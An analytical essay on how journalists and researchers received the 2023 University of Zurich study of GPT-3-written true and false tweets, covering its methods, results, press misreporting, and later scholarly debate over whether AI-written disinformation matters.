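# How the Press and Researchers Received Giovanni Spitale's GPT-3 Disinformation Study

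## What the study tested and what it found

GPT-3 is a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It writes by repeatedly predicting how a text is likely to continue. In June 2023, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani, three researchers at the University of Zurich, published *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, an experiment on how readers respond to GPT-3's writing about vaccines, climate change and other subjects that attract false claims. They showed 697 people tweets written by either real Twitter users or GPT-3, and asked whether each tweet was accurate and whether a person or an AI had written it. Participants failed to recognise a false tweet as false slightly more often when GPT-3 had written it. They also recognised true tweets more often when GPT-3 had written them, and this gain was about four times the size of the loss on false tweets.

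Giovanni Spitale, Federico Germani and Nikola Biller-Andorno worked at the university's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine. According to the university's staff pages, Spitale has a background in philosophy and a doctorate in medical sciences, Germani trained in molecular biology, and Biller-Andorno, a physician and philosopher, directs the institute. Spitale and Germani, then postdoctoral researchers, led the study, according to the university's press release, *GPT-3 Informs and Disinforms Us Better*. The three researchers were concerned with public health, particularly the "infodemic", the flood of true and false claims that came with COVID-19.

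*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3, had already shown that the model could pass for a human writer. About 80 Americans read short news articles and judged who or what had written each one. They were right about GPT-3's articles 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The Zurich group added a test of whether GPT-3's authorship changes how well people tell accurate claims from false ones. Anyone repeating their experiment would now need a different model, since OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it would withdraw the GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024.

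### The 220 tweets

Researchers usually reserve the word "disinformation" for falsehoods that somebody creates or spreads on purpose, and call the rest misinformation. Germani, Spitale and Biller-Andorno make this distinction in *The Dual Nature of AI in Information Dissemination* (2024), but their 2023 study counted any false, partly false or misleading content as disinformation, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. A tweet counted as false if any of its claims was wrong. The broader definition is sensible for a program, which has no intentions to examine, but it means that the "disinformation" from Twitter includes honest mistakes.

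The preprint that Spitale and colleagues posted in January 2023 describes the procedure in more detail than the journal version. They began with 14 topics and dropped three, including Bill Gates and population control, because a Twitter search found too few usable tweets. The remaining 11 were climate change, vaccine safety, the theory of evolution, COVID-19, mask safety, vaccines and autism, homeopathy as a cancer treatment, the flat Earth, 5G and COVID-19, antibiotics and viral infections, and the claim that COVID-19 is just influenza.

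To produce the synthetic tweets, Spitale and his colleagues asked GPT-3 for ten true and ten false tweets on each topic, using plain prompts such as "Write a tweet to explain why climate change is real". They adjusted the model's settings by trial and error until the output resembled social media posts, and cut sentences that the length limit had left unfinished. They collected the organic tweets, all of which they assumed people had written, through Twitter's advanced search. They aimed for 50 per topic and reached or nearly reached that number for every topic except homeopathy, for which they found 30.

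Spitale and Germani then judged every tweet independently and kept only those on which they agreed. From these they chose, for each topic, five organic true, five organic false, five synthetic true and five synthetic false tweets. This gave them 20 tweets per topic and 220 in all, 55 of each type. A script gave each tweet an invented user name and turned it into an image that looked like a screenshot. Participants saw no borderline tweets, so the scores measure how well people judged claims that two specialists found clear-cut.

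### The quiz

Spitale and his colleagues recruited participants in October and November 2022 through Facebook advertisements in the United States, Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Canada, on a budget of about €490. They aimed some of the advertisements at men and younger adults because a pilot had reached too few of them. As an incentive, everyone who finished the quiz got to see their score. Of 869 responses, the researchers removed 157 that were incomplete and 15 that were completed too quickly to be serious, which left 697. More women than men took part, people between 42 and 76 were well represented, and most participants held a bachelor's degree.

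Each participant judged 11 tweets, one from each topic, drawn at random from that topic's 20. On average, each person saw fewer than three of each type. Together, the participants made roughly 7,700 judgements.

The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses before collecting data, so that they could not change them to fit the results. Their main hypothesis was that AI-generated disinformation is more credible than disinformation written by people. They also expected accurate information to be more credible when AI-generated, and participants to be able to tell AI text from human text. They predicted that taking the quiz would raise participants' confidence in their ability to spot both disinformation and AI text. In the pilot, human-written false tweets had scored 0.89 and AI-generated ones 0.86. The researchers calculated that they needed at least 449 participants to detect a gap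 of that size.

### Accurate or false

The disinformation recognition score is the share of tweets, from 0 to 1, that a participant correctly judged accurate or false. The table gives the average score for each type of tweet. The column beside it restates this as the share of tweets that participants judged accurate, which for false tweets is how often the tweets fooled them.

| Type of tweet | Recognition score | Taken to be accurate | Attributed to a person | Seconds to answer |
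|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic true | 0.72 | 72% | 67% | 29.1 |
| Synthetic true | 0.84 | 84% | 66% | 21.0 |
| Organic false | 0.92 | 8% | 60% | 23.3 |
| Synthetic false | 0.89 | 11% | 60% | 19.9 |

The main hypothesis concerned the false tweets. Participants believed 8% of the organic ones and 11% of the synthetic ones, a difference of 3 percentage points. The P value is 0.0032, which means that a gap at least this large would occur about three times in a thousand if authorship made no difference. GPT-3's false tweets produced roughly a third more errors, but because the published scores are rounded to two decimals, the true figure could be anywhere from about a quarter more to about half more. In absolute terms, the gap is about 60 extra mistakes across the whole sample, or one for every twelve participants. Spitale and colleagues call the effect small but argue that small effects add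 up when the volume of text is large.

Participants scored 0.84 on true tweets written by GPT-3 and 0.72 on true tweets written by people, a gap of 12 points (P < 0.0001). Across true and false tweets combined, they were also more accurate on GPT-3's text, at 0.87 against 0.82. This is consistent with the finding on false tweets, because participants were more likely to call a tweet accurate when GPT-3 had written it, whether or not it was. That tendency lowered their score by 3 points on false tweets and raised it by 12 on true ones, and the quiz contained equal numbers of both.

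Participants also answered faster on synthetic tweets, taking about 20 seconds on average against 26 for organic ones, though the four types of tweet did not differ in length. Spitale and his colleagues infer that GPT-3's text is easier to read and understand. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they measured speed and accuracy, not comprehension. Missing context may be another part of the explanation. One of the true tweets that participants most often rejected opens with "Thanks" and goes on to mention a stepmother who died of cancer after trusting homeopathy. It reads like a reply taken out of its conversation, and a stranger has to work out which side the writer is on. GPT-3 was asked to explain why something is so, and its tweets mostly did that directly.

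The preprint's breakdown by topic complicates the main result. On six of the 11 topics (climate change, evolution, COVID-19, vaccines and autism, the flat Earth, and 5G), participants recognised GPT-3's false tweets better than any other type, including organic false tweets. The overall 3-point disadvantage must therefore come from the other five topics. On two of those, mask safety and antibiotics, GPT-3's false tweets had the lowest score of all four types. With only five tweets of each type per topic, one awkward tweet can change these averages a lot. The false tweets that participants most often accepted were two nearly identical warnings that a face mask may give its wearer a false sense of security, and a reader could fairly question whether that claim is false.

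Spitale and his colleagues also ran the analysis with the tweet, rather than the participant, as the unit. Organic true tweets again scored lowest and organic false tweets highest, but the overall advantage of synthetic over organic text (0.87 against 0.82) was no longer statistically significant.

### Person or AI

The AI recognition score is the share of tweets that a participant correctly attributed to a person or to an AI. The average score was 0.50 for both true and false tweets. The claim that people cannot tell GPT-3's tweets from human ones is based on this result. Spitale and colleagues describe the answers as essentially random.

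The 697 participants scored 0.63 on organic tweets and 0.37 on synthetic ones, which means they attributed 63% of the tweets in each group to a person. The two scores average 0.50, the score expected from random guessing, but participants answered "a person wrote this" more often than they would have by tossing coins.

The conclusion still holds, and the separate figures support it better than the average does, because participants said "person" about equally often whether a person or GPT-3 had written the tweet. The two rates were 67% and 66% for true tweets, and both were 60% for false ones. Participants were somewhat more likely to attribute a tweet to a person if it was true. Quoting only one score could mislead readers into thinking that people are fairly good at recognising human writing (0.63) or that GPT-3 seems more human than humans (0.37). Both scores result from participants'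 tendency to answer "person" whoever wrote the tweet.

The hypothesis that people could distinguish AI-written from human-written text therefore failed. The prediction about confidence in spotting AI text also failed. That confidence fell from about 2.7 to 1.7 on a five-point scale after the quiz, before participants had seen their scores. Spitale and his colleagues suggest that people give up on evaluating text critically when nothing in it reveals its origin, and call this "resignation theory". The drop could equally be a sensible correction, since participants had just spent several minutes on a task they were unable to do. Confidence in spotting disinformation rose, as predicted, from 3.05 to 3.49.

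### GPT-3's refusals and its own verdicts

GPT-3 produced accurate tweets in 99 of 101 cases when asked for them, and disinformation in 80 of 102 (78%) when asked for that. The authors put "obedience" and "disobedience" in quotation marks because they hold that the model has no intentions. They counted whether the text matched the request, so a correct tweet counted as "disobedience" if the prompt had called for a false one.

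GPT-3 produced false tweets for every request about climate change, vaccine safety, evolution and 5G, but for only three of ten about vaccines and autism and six of ten about the flat Earth. Spitale and colleagues suggest that the training data contains so much debunking of the supposed link between vaccines and autism that a model imitating that data will tend to debunk the link too, but they offer this as an assumption and did not test it. It is also unclear from these counts how the quiz could use five false synthetic tweets on every topic when GPT-3 is recorded as having produced only three on vaccines and autism.

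Spitale and his colleagues also had GPT-3 take the accuracy test. It did about as well as the participants on false tweets, with a success rate of 0.89 against their 0.90, but worse on true tweets, with 0.64 against 0.78, dismissing more than a third of them as disinformation. The published paper is inconsistent about which tweets GPT-3 judged. According to the main text, it judged all 220, but a figure caption limits the comparison to organic tweets. If the caption is right, the human score for true tweets should be 0.72, as in the preprint, and the human lead shrinks from 14 points to 8.

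Based on these results, Spitale and his colleagues proposed that in health emergencies GPT-3 should draft the messages and trained people should check them for accuracy. This reverses the usual plan, in which people write the information and AI helps to check it. The quiz provides more support for having GPT-3 write the messages than for having trained people check them. It compared GPT-3 with random Twitter users, not health agency staff, and its human judges were members of the public who had clicked on an advertisement.

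## How the press reported the study in 2023

The University of Zurich announced the study on 28 June 2023, the day it appeared in *Science Advances*, under the headline "GPT-3 Informs and Disinforms Us Better". Like the headline, the summary below it covers both halves of the result, describing GPT-3's accurate tweets as easier to understand and its false ones as harder to detect. The release's only figure from the experiment is the number of participants, so it does not give the size of either effect. Journalists had to read the paper to learn that Spitale and colleagues call the effect on detecting false tweets small.

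The university described GPT-3's performance with adjectives instead of numbers. It credited GPT-3 with "an unsettling knack for producing highly persuasive disinformation", although participants had correctly rejected 89% of GPT-3's false tweets. The German version, *GPT-3 informiert und fehlinformiert uns besser* (2023), called this talent "frightening". Both versions also warned of large disinformation campaigns on practically any topic, but GPT-3 had complied with only three of ten requests for false tweets about vaccines and autism.

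The release also went further than the paper on policy. In it, the researchers call for "stringent, evidence-based and ethically informed regulations", and Biller-Andorno says the findings underscore the importance of "proactive regulation". In the paper, Spitale and colleagues write that regulating training data will be crucial if the technology turns out to contribute to disinformation and worsen public health problems. They add that it might be necessary to restrict the models, for instance to trusted users such as research institutions, until people have efficient ways to identify disinformation. The paper's position is easier to defend, because a study of how people judge tweets cannot establish that a country needs a new law.

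The material that the University of Zurich sent to journalists through idw, a German science news service, included a link to the study's data and code and a statement from Spitale on why outsiders should be able to scrutinise them.

Swissinfo, the international service of the Swiss Broadcasting Corporation, strengthened a claim from the university's release in its article *AI tools better liars than people, says study*. It joined two separate sentences of the release into one quotation and attributed it to the study's authors. The university had written that people "could" exploit AI systems to run large campaigns, but Swissinfo omitted the "could" and quoted the authors as saying that the systems already have a knack for generating such campaigns.

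### The two fuller reports

MIT Technology Review quoted Spitale, who was alarmed by the result and expected GPT-4, OpenAI's newer model, to widen the gap. It also asked Jon Roozenbeek, a misinformation researcher at the University of Cambridge who had not worked on the study. He thought it was too early to panic. In the dozen other news reports discussed here, the only researchers who comment on the study are its authors.

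Participants believed 11% of the AI's false tweets and 8% of the human ones, a gap of 3 percentage points. MIT Technology Review gave the gap as "3%", which is easy to misread. *People likely to believe AI-generated tweets*, a report in the Indian news outlet Bizz Buzz, said participants were "three per cent less likely" to believe false tweets by people than false tweets by AI. Taken literally, that would mean they believed about 10.7% of the human ones, a difference too small for a quiz of this size to detect.

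Fast Company Middle East's *People believe GPT-3-created disinformation more readily than human-generated disinformation* expressed the same gap as "37.5% higher", which is 3 divided by 8. The calculation is legitimate, but the decimal implies more precision than the rounded published scores support. The figure also sounds alarming to a reader who doesn't know that it starts from 8%, which the article left out, though it gave the 11%. The article also mistook shares of answers for shares of people, reporting that 92% of participants could identify human-written disinformation and recognise the AI's accurate tweets. The second score was 84%, which the article gives correctly two paragraphs later.

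The Verge's report was the most complete. In *AI-generated tweets might be more convincing than real people, research finds*, Calma covered both accurate and false tweets and described GPT-3's false tweets as only "slightly more effective" at deceiving participants. She reported that GPT-3 was worse than people at recognising accurate tweets and sometimes failed to produce falsehoods on request. She also noted that participants saw each tweet alone, without the profile picture or posting history that might reveal a bot.

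She also listed as a limitation that the researchers could not be sure people had written the Twitter posts without help from "apps like ChatGPT". The paper mentions only "AI tools". People are unlikely to have used ChatGPT itself, because OpenAI released it at the end of November 2022 and the researchers had begun showing the tweets to participants in October.

Calma's main mistake was writing that participants were "more likely to trust GPT-3 than other human beings". Participants did not know who had written each text and usually guessed that a person had, so they were trusting the texts rather than GPT-3.

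The study supports the looser claim in her headline, that AI tweets might be more convincing, and the headline of Business Insider's *People are more likely to believe AI-generated tweets* (2023). Averaged over true and false tweets, participants accepted about 48% of GPT-3's tweets as accurate and 40% of those from Twitter. But four-fifths of that difference comes from participants believing GPT-3's true tweets more often than Twitter's true tweets, which few readers would guess from either headline.

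### What the researchers told reporters

Some of the alarm in the coverage came from the researchers themselves. Spitale told Calma that people could easily weaponise such systems to produce "storms of disinformation". But he also called the technology "an amplifier of human intentionality" and recommended teaching critical thinking as the best long-term defence. He told Fast Company Middle East that regulators were too slow and that "we are reaching a point of no return".

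He also told Fast Company that the result on false tweets "was a surprise", because the main focus had been on whether people could tell human from AI text. This account is hard to reconcile with the study's registered main hypothesis, which predicted exactly that result. He explained the result with a hunch that GPT-3 nearly always builds a tweet's argument the same way, whether the content is true or false.

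*Artificial intelligence can seem more human than actual humans on social media* (Dolan, 2023) reported on 22 July an interview that Germani gave to the psychology news site PsyPost. Germani said the "most surprising discovery" was that participants were often more likely to take AI text for human writing than text by an actual person. The published averages don't support this, since they are almost identical for AI and human tweets across the whole set. Germani may have had particular tweets in mind, because the supplement lists the synthetic ones that participants most often mistook for human.

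PsyPost put the claim in its headline, and Fox News, drawing on PsyPost, did the same in *AI appears more human on social media than actual humans*. Further down, Fox News described the "most surprising" finding as people's inability to tell GPT-3's tweets from human ones. That is a different result, because if participants had consistently picked GPT-3's tweets as the human ones, they would have been telling the two apart but mislabeling them.

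In the same interview, Germani gave the best caveat that either author offered the press. He told Dolan that the experiment took place in a controlled setting and that "we have yet to fully understand the real-world implications". He wanted larger studies on social media platforms to see how people interact with AI-generated text and whether it changes their behaviour. Fox News kept this caveat, but it came at the end of the article.

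### Recurring errors

Several outlets named the wrong model. The Swiss news agency Keystone-SDA attributed the tweets to "Chat GPT" in a story that The Swiss Times ran as *Switzerland* (2023). The Debrief's *Can You Tell the Difference?* referred throughout to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and dated it to 2020. The Verge also seems to have named the wrong model at first, because a feed copy of its opening has "Chat-GPT" where the later text has GPT-3. The Canadian broadcaster CTV News named the right model in *New study confirms GPT-3 can spread disinformation online faster, more convincingly*, but described it as the one "that powers ChatGPT". By then ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, with GPT-4 for paying users, as Calma explained.

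Spitale and colleagues may have encouraged this confusion by calling ChatGPT a simpler "interface to GPT-3" in their paper. The mistake still matters because ChatGPT was the product readers knew and used, and many would have concluded that the researchers had tested it.

Errors about the journal did less harm. Fast Company said the study had appeared in *Science*, a different and more selective journal from the same publisher. Tech.co's *ChatGPT Makes Spotting Fake News Impossible for Most People* called the journal "Scientific Advances".

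The most common fault was leaving out the size of the effect. Eight of the 12 reports in the table give no indication of it.

| Report | Model named | Size of the gap on false tweets | Benefit for accurate information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calma (The Verge) | GPT-3 | "Slightly more effective" | Yes |
| Business Insider | GPT-3 | None | Yes |
| Fast Company Middle East | GPT-3 | 11%, "37.5% higher" | Yes |
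| The Swiss Times (Keystone-SDA) | "Chat GPT" | 92% against 89% | Clearer text, useful in a crisis |
| Bizz Buzz | GPT-3 | "Three per cent" | No |
| TheWrap | GPT-3 | None | Yes |
| CTV News | GPT-3, "powers ChatGPT" | None | Yes |
| Tech.co | ChatGPT in the headline, GPT-3 in the text | None | Yes |
| Swissinfo | GPT-3 | None | Clearer text only |
| Dolan (PsyPost) | GPT-3 | None | Yes |
| Fox News | GPT-3, after an opening about ChatGPT | None | Yes |
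| The Debrief | "ChatGPT-3" | None | Yes |

Keystone-SDA's short item got the model wrong, but it was the only one of the 12 to print both recognition scores for false tweets. The two scores show that people recognized most of the false tweets, whether a person or GPT-3 had written them.

Participants rejected 89% of the false tweets but found it close to impossible to tell GPT-3's tweets from human ones. Tech.co's headline confused the two tasks and presented false claims as the thing people could hardly spot. Tech.co also argued that education is not always a sufficient defence, because most participants held a degree. Their success in rejecting false tweets is poor evidence for that, and Tech.co cited no comparison with less educated participants.

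Reporters also presented findings about recognition as findings about persuasion. To show that a text persuades, researchers have to compare the beliefs of people who read it with those of people who did not. Spitale and his colleagues asked participants to judge the accuracy of each tweet and had no such comparison group. A participant who marked a false tweet as accurate may already have believed its claim. Yet Keystone-SDA called the AI's misinformation "even more persuasive" than people's, and Fast Company wrote of its "persuasiveness". Both were close to the university's own phrase, "highly persuasive disinformation", so the error did not start with the press.

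Fast Company suggested that Russian, Chinese and North Korean propaganda operations could replace their staff with AI and fool the public more successfully. The human-written false tweets in the quiz came from random Twitter users, so the result doesn't directly show how GPT-3 would compare with professional propagandists.

CTV News misread the finding about speed when it wrote in its headline that GPT-3 spreads disinformation "faster". The researchers measured how quickly participants judged a tweet, and nobody in the experiment shared anything. Spitale and colleagues call GPT-3's text more "efficient", meaning that readers process it quickly and as its writer intended. CTV News quoted a sentence containing that word but left out the definition. TheWrap made a similar error in its title, *OpenAI’s GPT-3 Is Better Than Humans at Creating, Tweeting Fake News*, since GPT-3 wrote the texts but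 never posted them.

Press coverage gave more attention to GPT-3's benefit for accurate information than the headlines suggest, and only Bizz Buzz omitted it. TheWrap used "fake news" in its headline but told readers that GPT-3 was better at both fooling and informing people. It also reported the paper's conditional position on regulation, and was more faithful on that point than the university's release. Business Insider correctly added that participants found it easier overall to judge whether a tweet was true when GPT-3 had written it, a finding most of the others missed.

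Seven of the 12 headlines mention only disinformation or lying, and none mentions the gain on accurate tweets, which was larger than the effect for disinformation.

The same selective account appears in at least one official database. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm from AI. It logged the coverage as *Study Finds AI-Generated Disinformation More Convincing Than Human Lies* and classed it as an "AI Hazard", meaning that harm could plausibly follow, rather than an "AI Incident", because no report described actual harm. That classification is reasonable, but the summary, which the OECD labels as AI-generated and not its official view, omits the accurate tweets. The "human lies" in the title also include honest mistakes by Twitter users.

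## How researchers have read the result

Researchers have drawn three lessons from the 3-point gap on false tweets. Some take it as a warning about what AI could do to public debate, and others as a limited finding about how people judge short texts. Still others doubt that better-written falsehoods would change much, though the leading advocates of that view have not discussed the study. None of them contests the numbers, but they disagree about how much a small effect matters.

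### A small gap and many messages

Spitale and colleagues argue for the warning in their own paper. They concede that the gap is small but call it meaningful, because a slight advantage can have a substantial effect on public health once people read enough messages, and because GPT-4 or later models could widen it. They chose Twitter partly because automated accounts were already so active there, citing an estimate that bots were about 5% of users and posted 20 to 29% of the content. They also expected AI text to become harder to spot, for instance if someone asked the model to invent people and then write the tweets those people would post, though they did not test this.

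Their multiplication is correct but incomplete. If people read false tweets a million times and judged them as the participants did, they would accept about 80,000 if people had written the tweets and 110,000 if GPT-3 had. But two million readings of the human tweets would produce 160,000 acceptances with no improvement in the writing. The worry about volume is therefore mostly about how cheaply tweets can be produced, and it would stand even if the quiz had found no gap. It also assumes that people would read the extra tweets. Accurate information benefits too, since a million readings of accurate tweets would produce about 120,000 more correct acceptances if GPT-3 rather than people had written them, and Spitale and colleagues do say that small differences matter in both directions.

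The three researchers were less careful a year later. Spitale, Germani and Biller-Andorno (2024), in *Disruptive Technologies and Open Science*, wrote that AI disinformation "tends to sound more credible and simpler to understand", without saying by how much. They discussed whether researchers should freely share tools like their tweet-writing program, and warned that anyone who connected it to a Twitter bot could use it to "destabilize democracies" and cripple healthcare systems. This warning is a prediction about what people would do after reading the tweets, which the quiz did not measure.

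Sander van der Linden, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge who studies misinformation, cited the experiment in *Wired* when he predicted that AI-made fake news would feature in the 2024 elections.

In *Research can help to tackle AI-generated disinformation*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Feuerriegel, DiResta and colleagues (2023) cite the study and an earlier experiment on news articles for the claim that AI can write disinformation that is "hard to detect by humans". The citation is sound if "detect" means recognising that an AI wrote the text, but misleading if it means recognising that the text is false, which participants did 89% of the time. Feuerriegel and colleagues add that such text is hard to detect because it can mimic reliable sources and trusted communicators. The Zurich experiment does not support that explanation, because its synthetic tweets appeared under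 the invented names of ordinary users.

Their practical advice fits the experiment better. If readers can no longer tell from the wording where a text came from, they need other cues, such as who posted it and whether it links to known sources. Participants in the quiz had no such cues and could not tell who had written what. Feuerriegel and colleagues also note that the effect of disinformation depends partly on its reach. They evidently did not think existing experiments had settled the matter, since they call for causal studies of how AI-generated content changes behaviour.

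### A finding about short texts

Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, read the study more narrowly. Their review separates five outcomes: the capacity to produce false content, its spread, its credibility to readers, changes in behaviour and clinical harm. They warn that evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the next. Spitale and colleagues showed that GPT-3 could produce false tweets and measured how credible readers found them, which covers two of the five. Baydili and colleagues therefore do not infer from the result that AI persuades better on every health topic or in every setting.

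The topic breakdown in the preprint supports Baydili and colleagues' reading, since participants recognised GPT-3's false tweets better than human ones on six of the 11 topics. But they depart from that reading in the introduction to the same review, where they write that the AI's disinformation "was found to be more persuasive". They also describe the tweets there as health messages, although some were about evolution and the flat Earth.

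They also conclude that readers of short texts cannot reliably infer either origin or accuracy from the language alone. The claim about origin is well supported, but the claim about accuracy is harder to infer from this experiment because participants correctly judged the accuracy of more than four-fifths of the tweets. They may have relied on what they already knew about vaccines or climate change and paid little attention to style, but the quiz was not designed to separate the effects of knowledge and style.

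Spitale and colleagues give another reason for caution. A P value depends on the size of the sample as well as the size of the gap, so a large enough sample can make a trivial difference statistically significant. They list this as a limitation and advise readers to consider the effect size. The warning is slightly odd in their case, because they planned the sample size to detect a gap of 3 points, which is roughly what they found, and the 697 responses they analysed were only about 50% more than they needed. They classify an effect as small if it explains no more than 1% of the variation in scores, which is a useful convention but cannot settle whether 3 points matter to public health.

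The three researchers also generalise further than Baydili and colleagues would allow. They suggest their results could extend to other social media platforms, and to any other form of communication bots can use, because their tweets resembled Facebook or Instagram posts. That is a reasonable guess about short posts, but they tested only tweets.

### Whether better falsehoods would change much

Jon Roozenbeek told MIT Technology Review that it was too early to panic. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) soon made a fuller case for that view in *Misinformation reloaded?*, arguing that fears about generative AI and misinformation were "overblown". Their essay does not discuss the Zurich study or its data, but it challenges the assumption that makes a 3-point gap alarming.

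They argue that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. False stories are already plentiful and free, and most go unnoticed. A small group of very active users consumes most of them, and these users differ from others in their low trust in institutions or strong partisanship, not in their access to false content. Since AI increases neither their demand for false stories nor the time they have to read them, most additional stories would go unread. Because unread messages have no effect, this argument directly answers the claim that small effects add up over many messages.

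On quality, Simon, Altay and Mercier pointed out that people who spread falsehoods could already have made them look more professional but often did not bother. Most of the public gets its news from a few mainstream outlets and would rarely see the improved versions. Reliable sources can use AI too. Because reliable content is so much more common, the researchers estimated that the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as the appeal of reliable content to tip the balance. They knew of no argument for so large an imbalance.

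The quiz allows a rough check of this claim. If someone reads 20 true posts for every false one, and GPT-3 writes them all instead of Twitter users, then at the quiz's rates the reader would accept on average 2.4 more true posts (20 × 0.12) and 0.03 more false ones (1 × 0.03), a ratio of 80 to 1. With 100 true posts for every false one, the ratio is 400 to 1. To cancel the benefit, GPT-3's advantage would have to be at least 20 times as large on false tweets as on true ones, whereas in the quiz it was a quarter as large.

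A critic could object that proportional growth is the better measure. Acceptance of false tweets grew by about 38%, from 8% to 11%, while acceptance of true tweets grew by about 17%, from 72% to 84%. By this measure, acceptance of false tweets grew about twice as much as acceptance of true ones, which is still far short of 20 times.

The quiz fits the sceptics' argument but does not prove it, because this calculation depends on assumptions in their favour. It assumes that AI replaces the writers of both true and false posts, but a propagandist may adopt it sooner than a newspaper. The 12-point gain is also relative to random Twitter users, some of whose true tweets were hard to follow out of context. A health agency or a newspaper probably writes more clearly and would gain less. The calculation also gives every accepted post the same weight, although one false claim about a cancer treatment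 could do more harm than several true tweets about the shape of the Earth could do good.

*International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of research on the risks of AI, describes a similar view among some researchers, who think distribution is the main obstacle to manipulating public opinion with AI. Its successor, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), concludes that in experiments AI-generated content can influence beliefs at least as effectively as non-expert humans can. The two points are compatible, because researchers give participants the content to read, so the experiments don't test distribution.

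### The evidence from the 2024 elections

Two of the three sceptics returned to the question after a year in which nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, collected estimates of how much AI-made content had circulated:

- In India, researchers examined 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages and found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen.
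- The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) in the British general election, and 11 in the European Union and French elections combined.
- In the United States, about 6% of the election misinformation that the News Literacy Project catalogued involved AI.
- Meta reported that AI-generated content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during the elections.

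AI-made fakes did appear in 2024, as van der Linden had predicted, but out-of-context images and plain false statements were much more common.

These figures are stronger evidence about fake images and voices than about text. A count of AI-generated content includes only what someone has identified as such, and participants in the Zurich quiz could not identify GPT-3's tweets. If a campaign had posted thousands of AI-written tweets in 2024, many could have been counted as human misinformation, so low counts cannot show that AI-written text was rare.

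Simon and Altay also argue that if AI had swayed voters in large numbers, it would have left traces, such as results that departed from the polls. They cite research into political advertising, including a field experiment that showed about 1.7 million American voters an average of 754 adverts each over eight months, with minimal impact. If that many adverts have so little effect, a slightly more credible tweet is unlikely to swing an election. They write that this evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but leaves room for subtle ones, and that researchers need much better data. An extra 3 false tweets accepted in every 100 would be a subtle effect.

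Simon and Altay also partly changed their position on content quality. In 2023 they and Mercier stressed that AI could help reliable sources too. By 2025 Simon and Altay assumed that cheaper high-quality content would benefit producers of misinformation proportionally more, because news organisations have a reputation to lose if they use AI carelessly. They still doubt that this matters much, because they think people accept a false story largely when it suits their politics or comes from someone they trust, and a crude fake is often good enough for that. They call it "an open empirical question" whether polished fakes persuade better.

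One of the studies they cite, which Altay co-wrote, analysed experiments with more than 194,000 people in 40 countries. It found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. Spitale's participants showed the same pattern in the Zurich quiz, rejecting 91% of the false tweets but accepting only 78% of the true ones. Disbelieving true tweets was their more common mistake, and they made it less often when GPT-3 had written the tweet.

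Elections only partly test the warning, however. Spitale and colleagues were mainly worried about public health, where a false claim can do harm by putting a few thousand parents off a vaccine, without visibly shifting national opinion. Simon and Altay also limit their conclusions to broadly democratic countries.

### What the paper is cited for

Later researchers cite the experiment for claims of different strength. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025) gives both recognition scores for false tweets, 0.92 and 0.89, and takes them to imply that the AI was "better at misinforming people". That is accurate for the average across topics, and the scores show readers how small the difference was. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, cite the study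 alongside Goldstein and colleagues' propaganda experiment for the weaker claim that AI writes falsehoods "as persuasive as" those by people. This is more cautious than the study's own title, which says that GPT-3 does better.

The word "persuasive" is a bigger problem than the choice between "better" and "equal", because Spitale and colleagues never measured whether anyone changed their mind. The university's press release made this mistake first, and it still appears in the research literature three years later. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, also lists the experiment among its references.

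Feuerriegel, Baydili and Guo, each writing with colleagues, cite the study as evidence about disinformation or about people's inability to recognise AI text. None of them mentions, when citing it, that participants recognised GPT-3's true tweets as true more often than human ones. Researchers studying AI disinformation naturally cite the part they need, but like the newspaper headlines, they leave out the larger of the two results.

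A few searches of PubMed, a preprint archive and the web found no published comments on the study, no critiques or reanalyses, and no replies to Simon and Altay's review. The tweets, raw answers and code are all public, so anyone can recheck the Zurich result.

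## Whether the result holds for later models, other formats and other people

Spitale and colleagues tested one model's tweets on one group of people, and did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. Other experiments differ from theirs in the model, the format, the participants or the outcome measured, usually in several of these at once, so it takes some care to work out what explains any difference in results.

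### Persuasion and longer texts

The closest comparison is a persuasion experiment that also used GPT-3. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared the model's articles with real propaganda. They started with six articles of 151 to 308 words that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with the Iranian or Russian state. For each article, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences stating its main point and three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects as examples of style. GPT-3 wrote three versions per topic, 18 in all.

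The team also reduced each original to a one-sentence thesis, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 US adults. Each respondent read articles on two of the six topics and rated the theses of all six, so the ratings for the other four topics served as the control.

| What respondents read | Share who agreed with the thesis |
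|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, with better-written prompts | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, with better-written prompts and only the best article per topic | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19.1 points and the originals by 23. The 3.9-point gap is about as large as the one on false tweets in the Zurich quiz, but here it favors the human writers. The gap was no longer statistically significant when the team removed the two articles that missed the point, or when a fluent English speaker improved the prompts.

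The 52.7% figure needs more caution because Goldstein and colleagues chose the best article on each topic based on which had won the most agreement in the survey itself. A propagandist without such a survey would have to guess which article was best, and the best of three attempts will tend to beat a single original partly by luck.

They chose articles over tweets because language models usually perform worse as texts get longer, which made articles a hard test. They write that earlier research asked whether people find AI-written news credible and whether they "recognize when AI-generated content is false", a description that fits the Zurich quiz. They say this research had not compared how persuasive AI-written text is with how persuasive real propaganda is.

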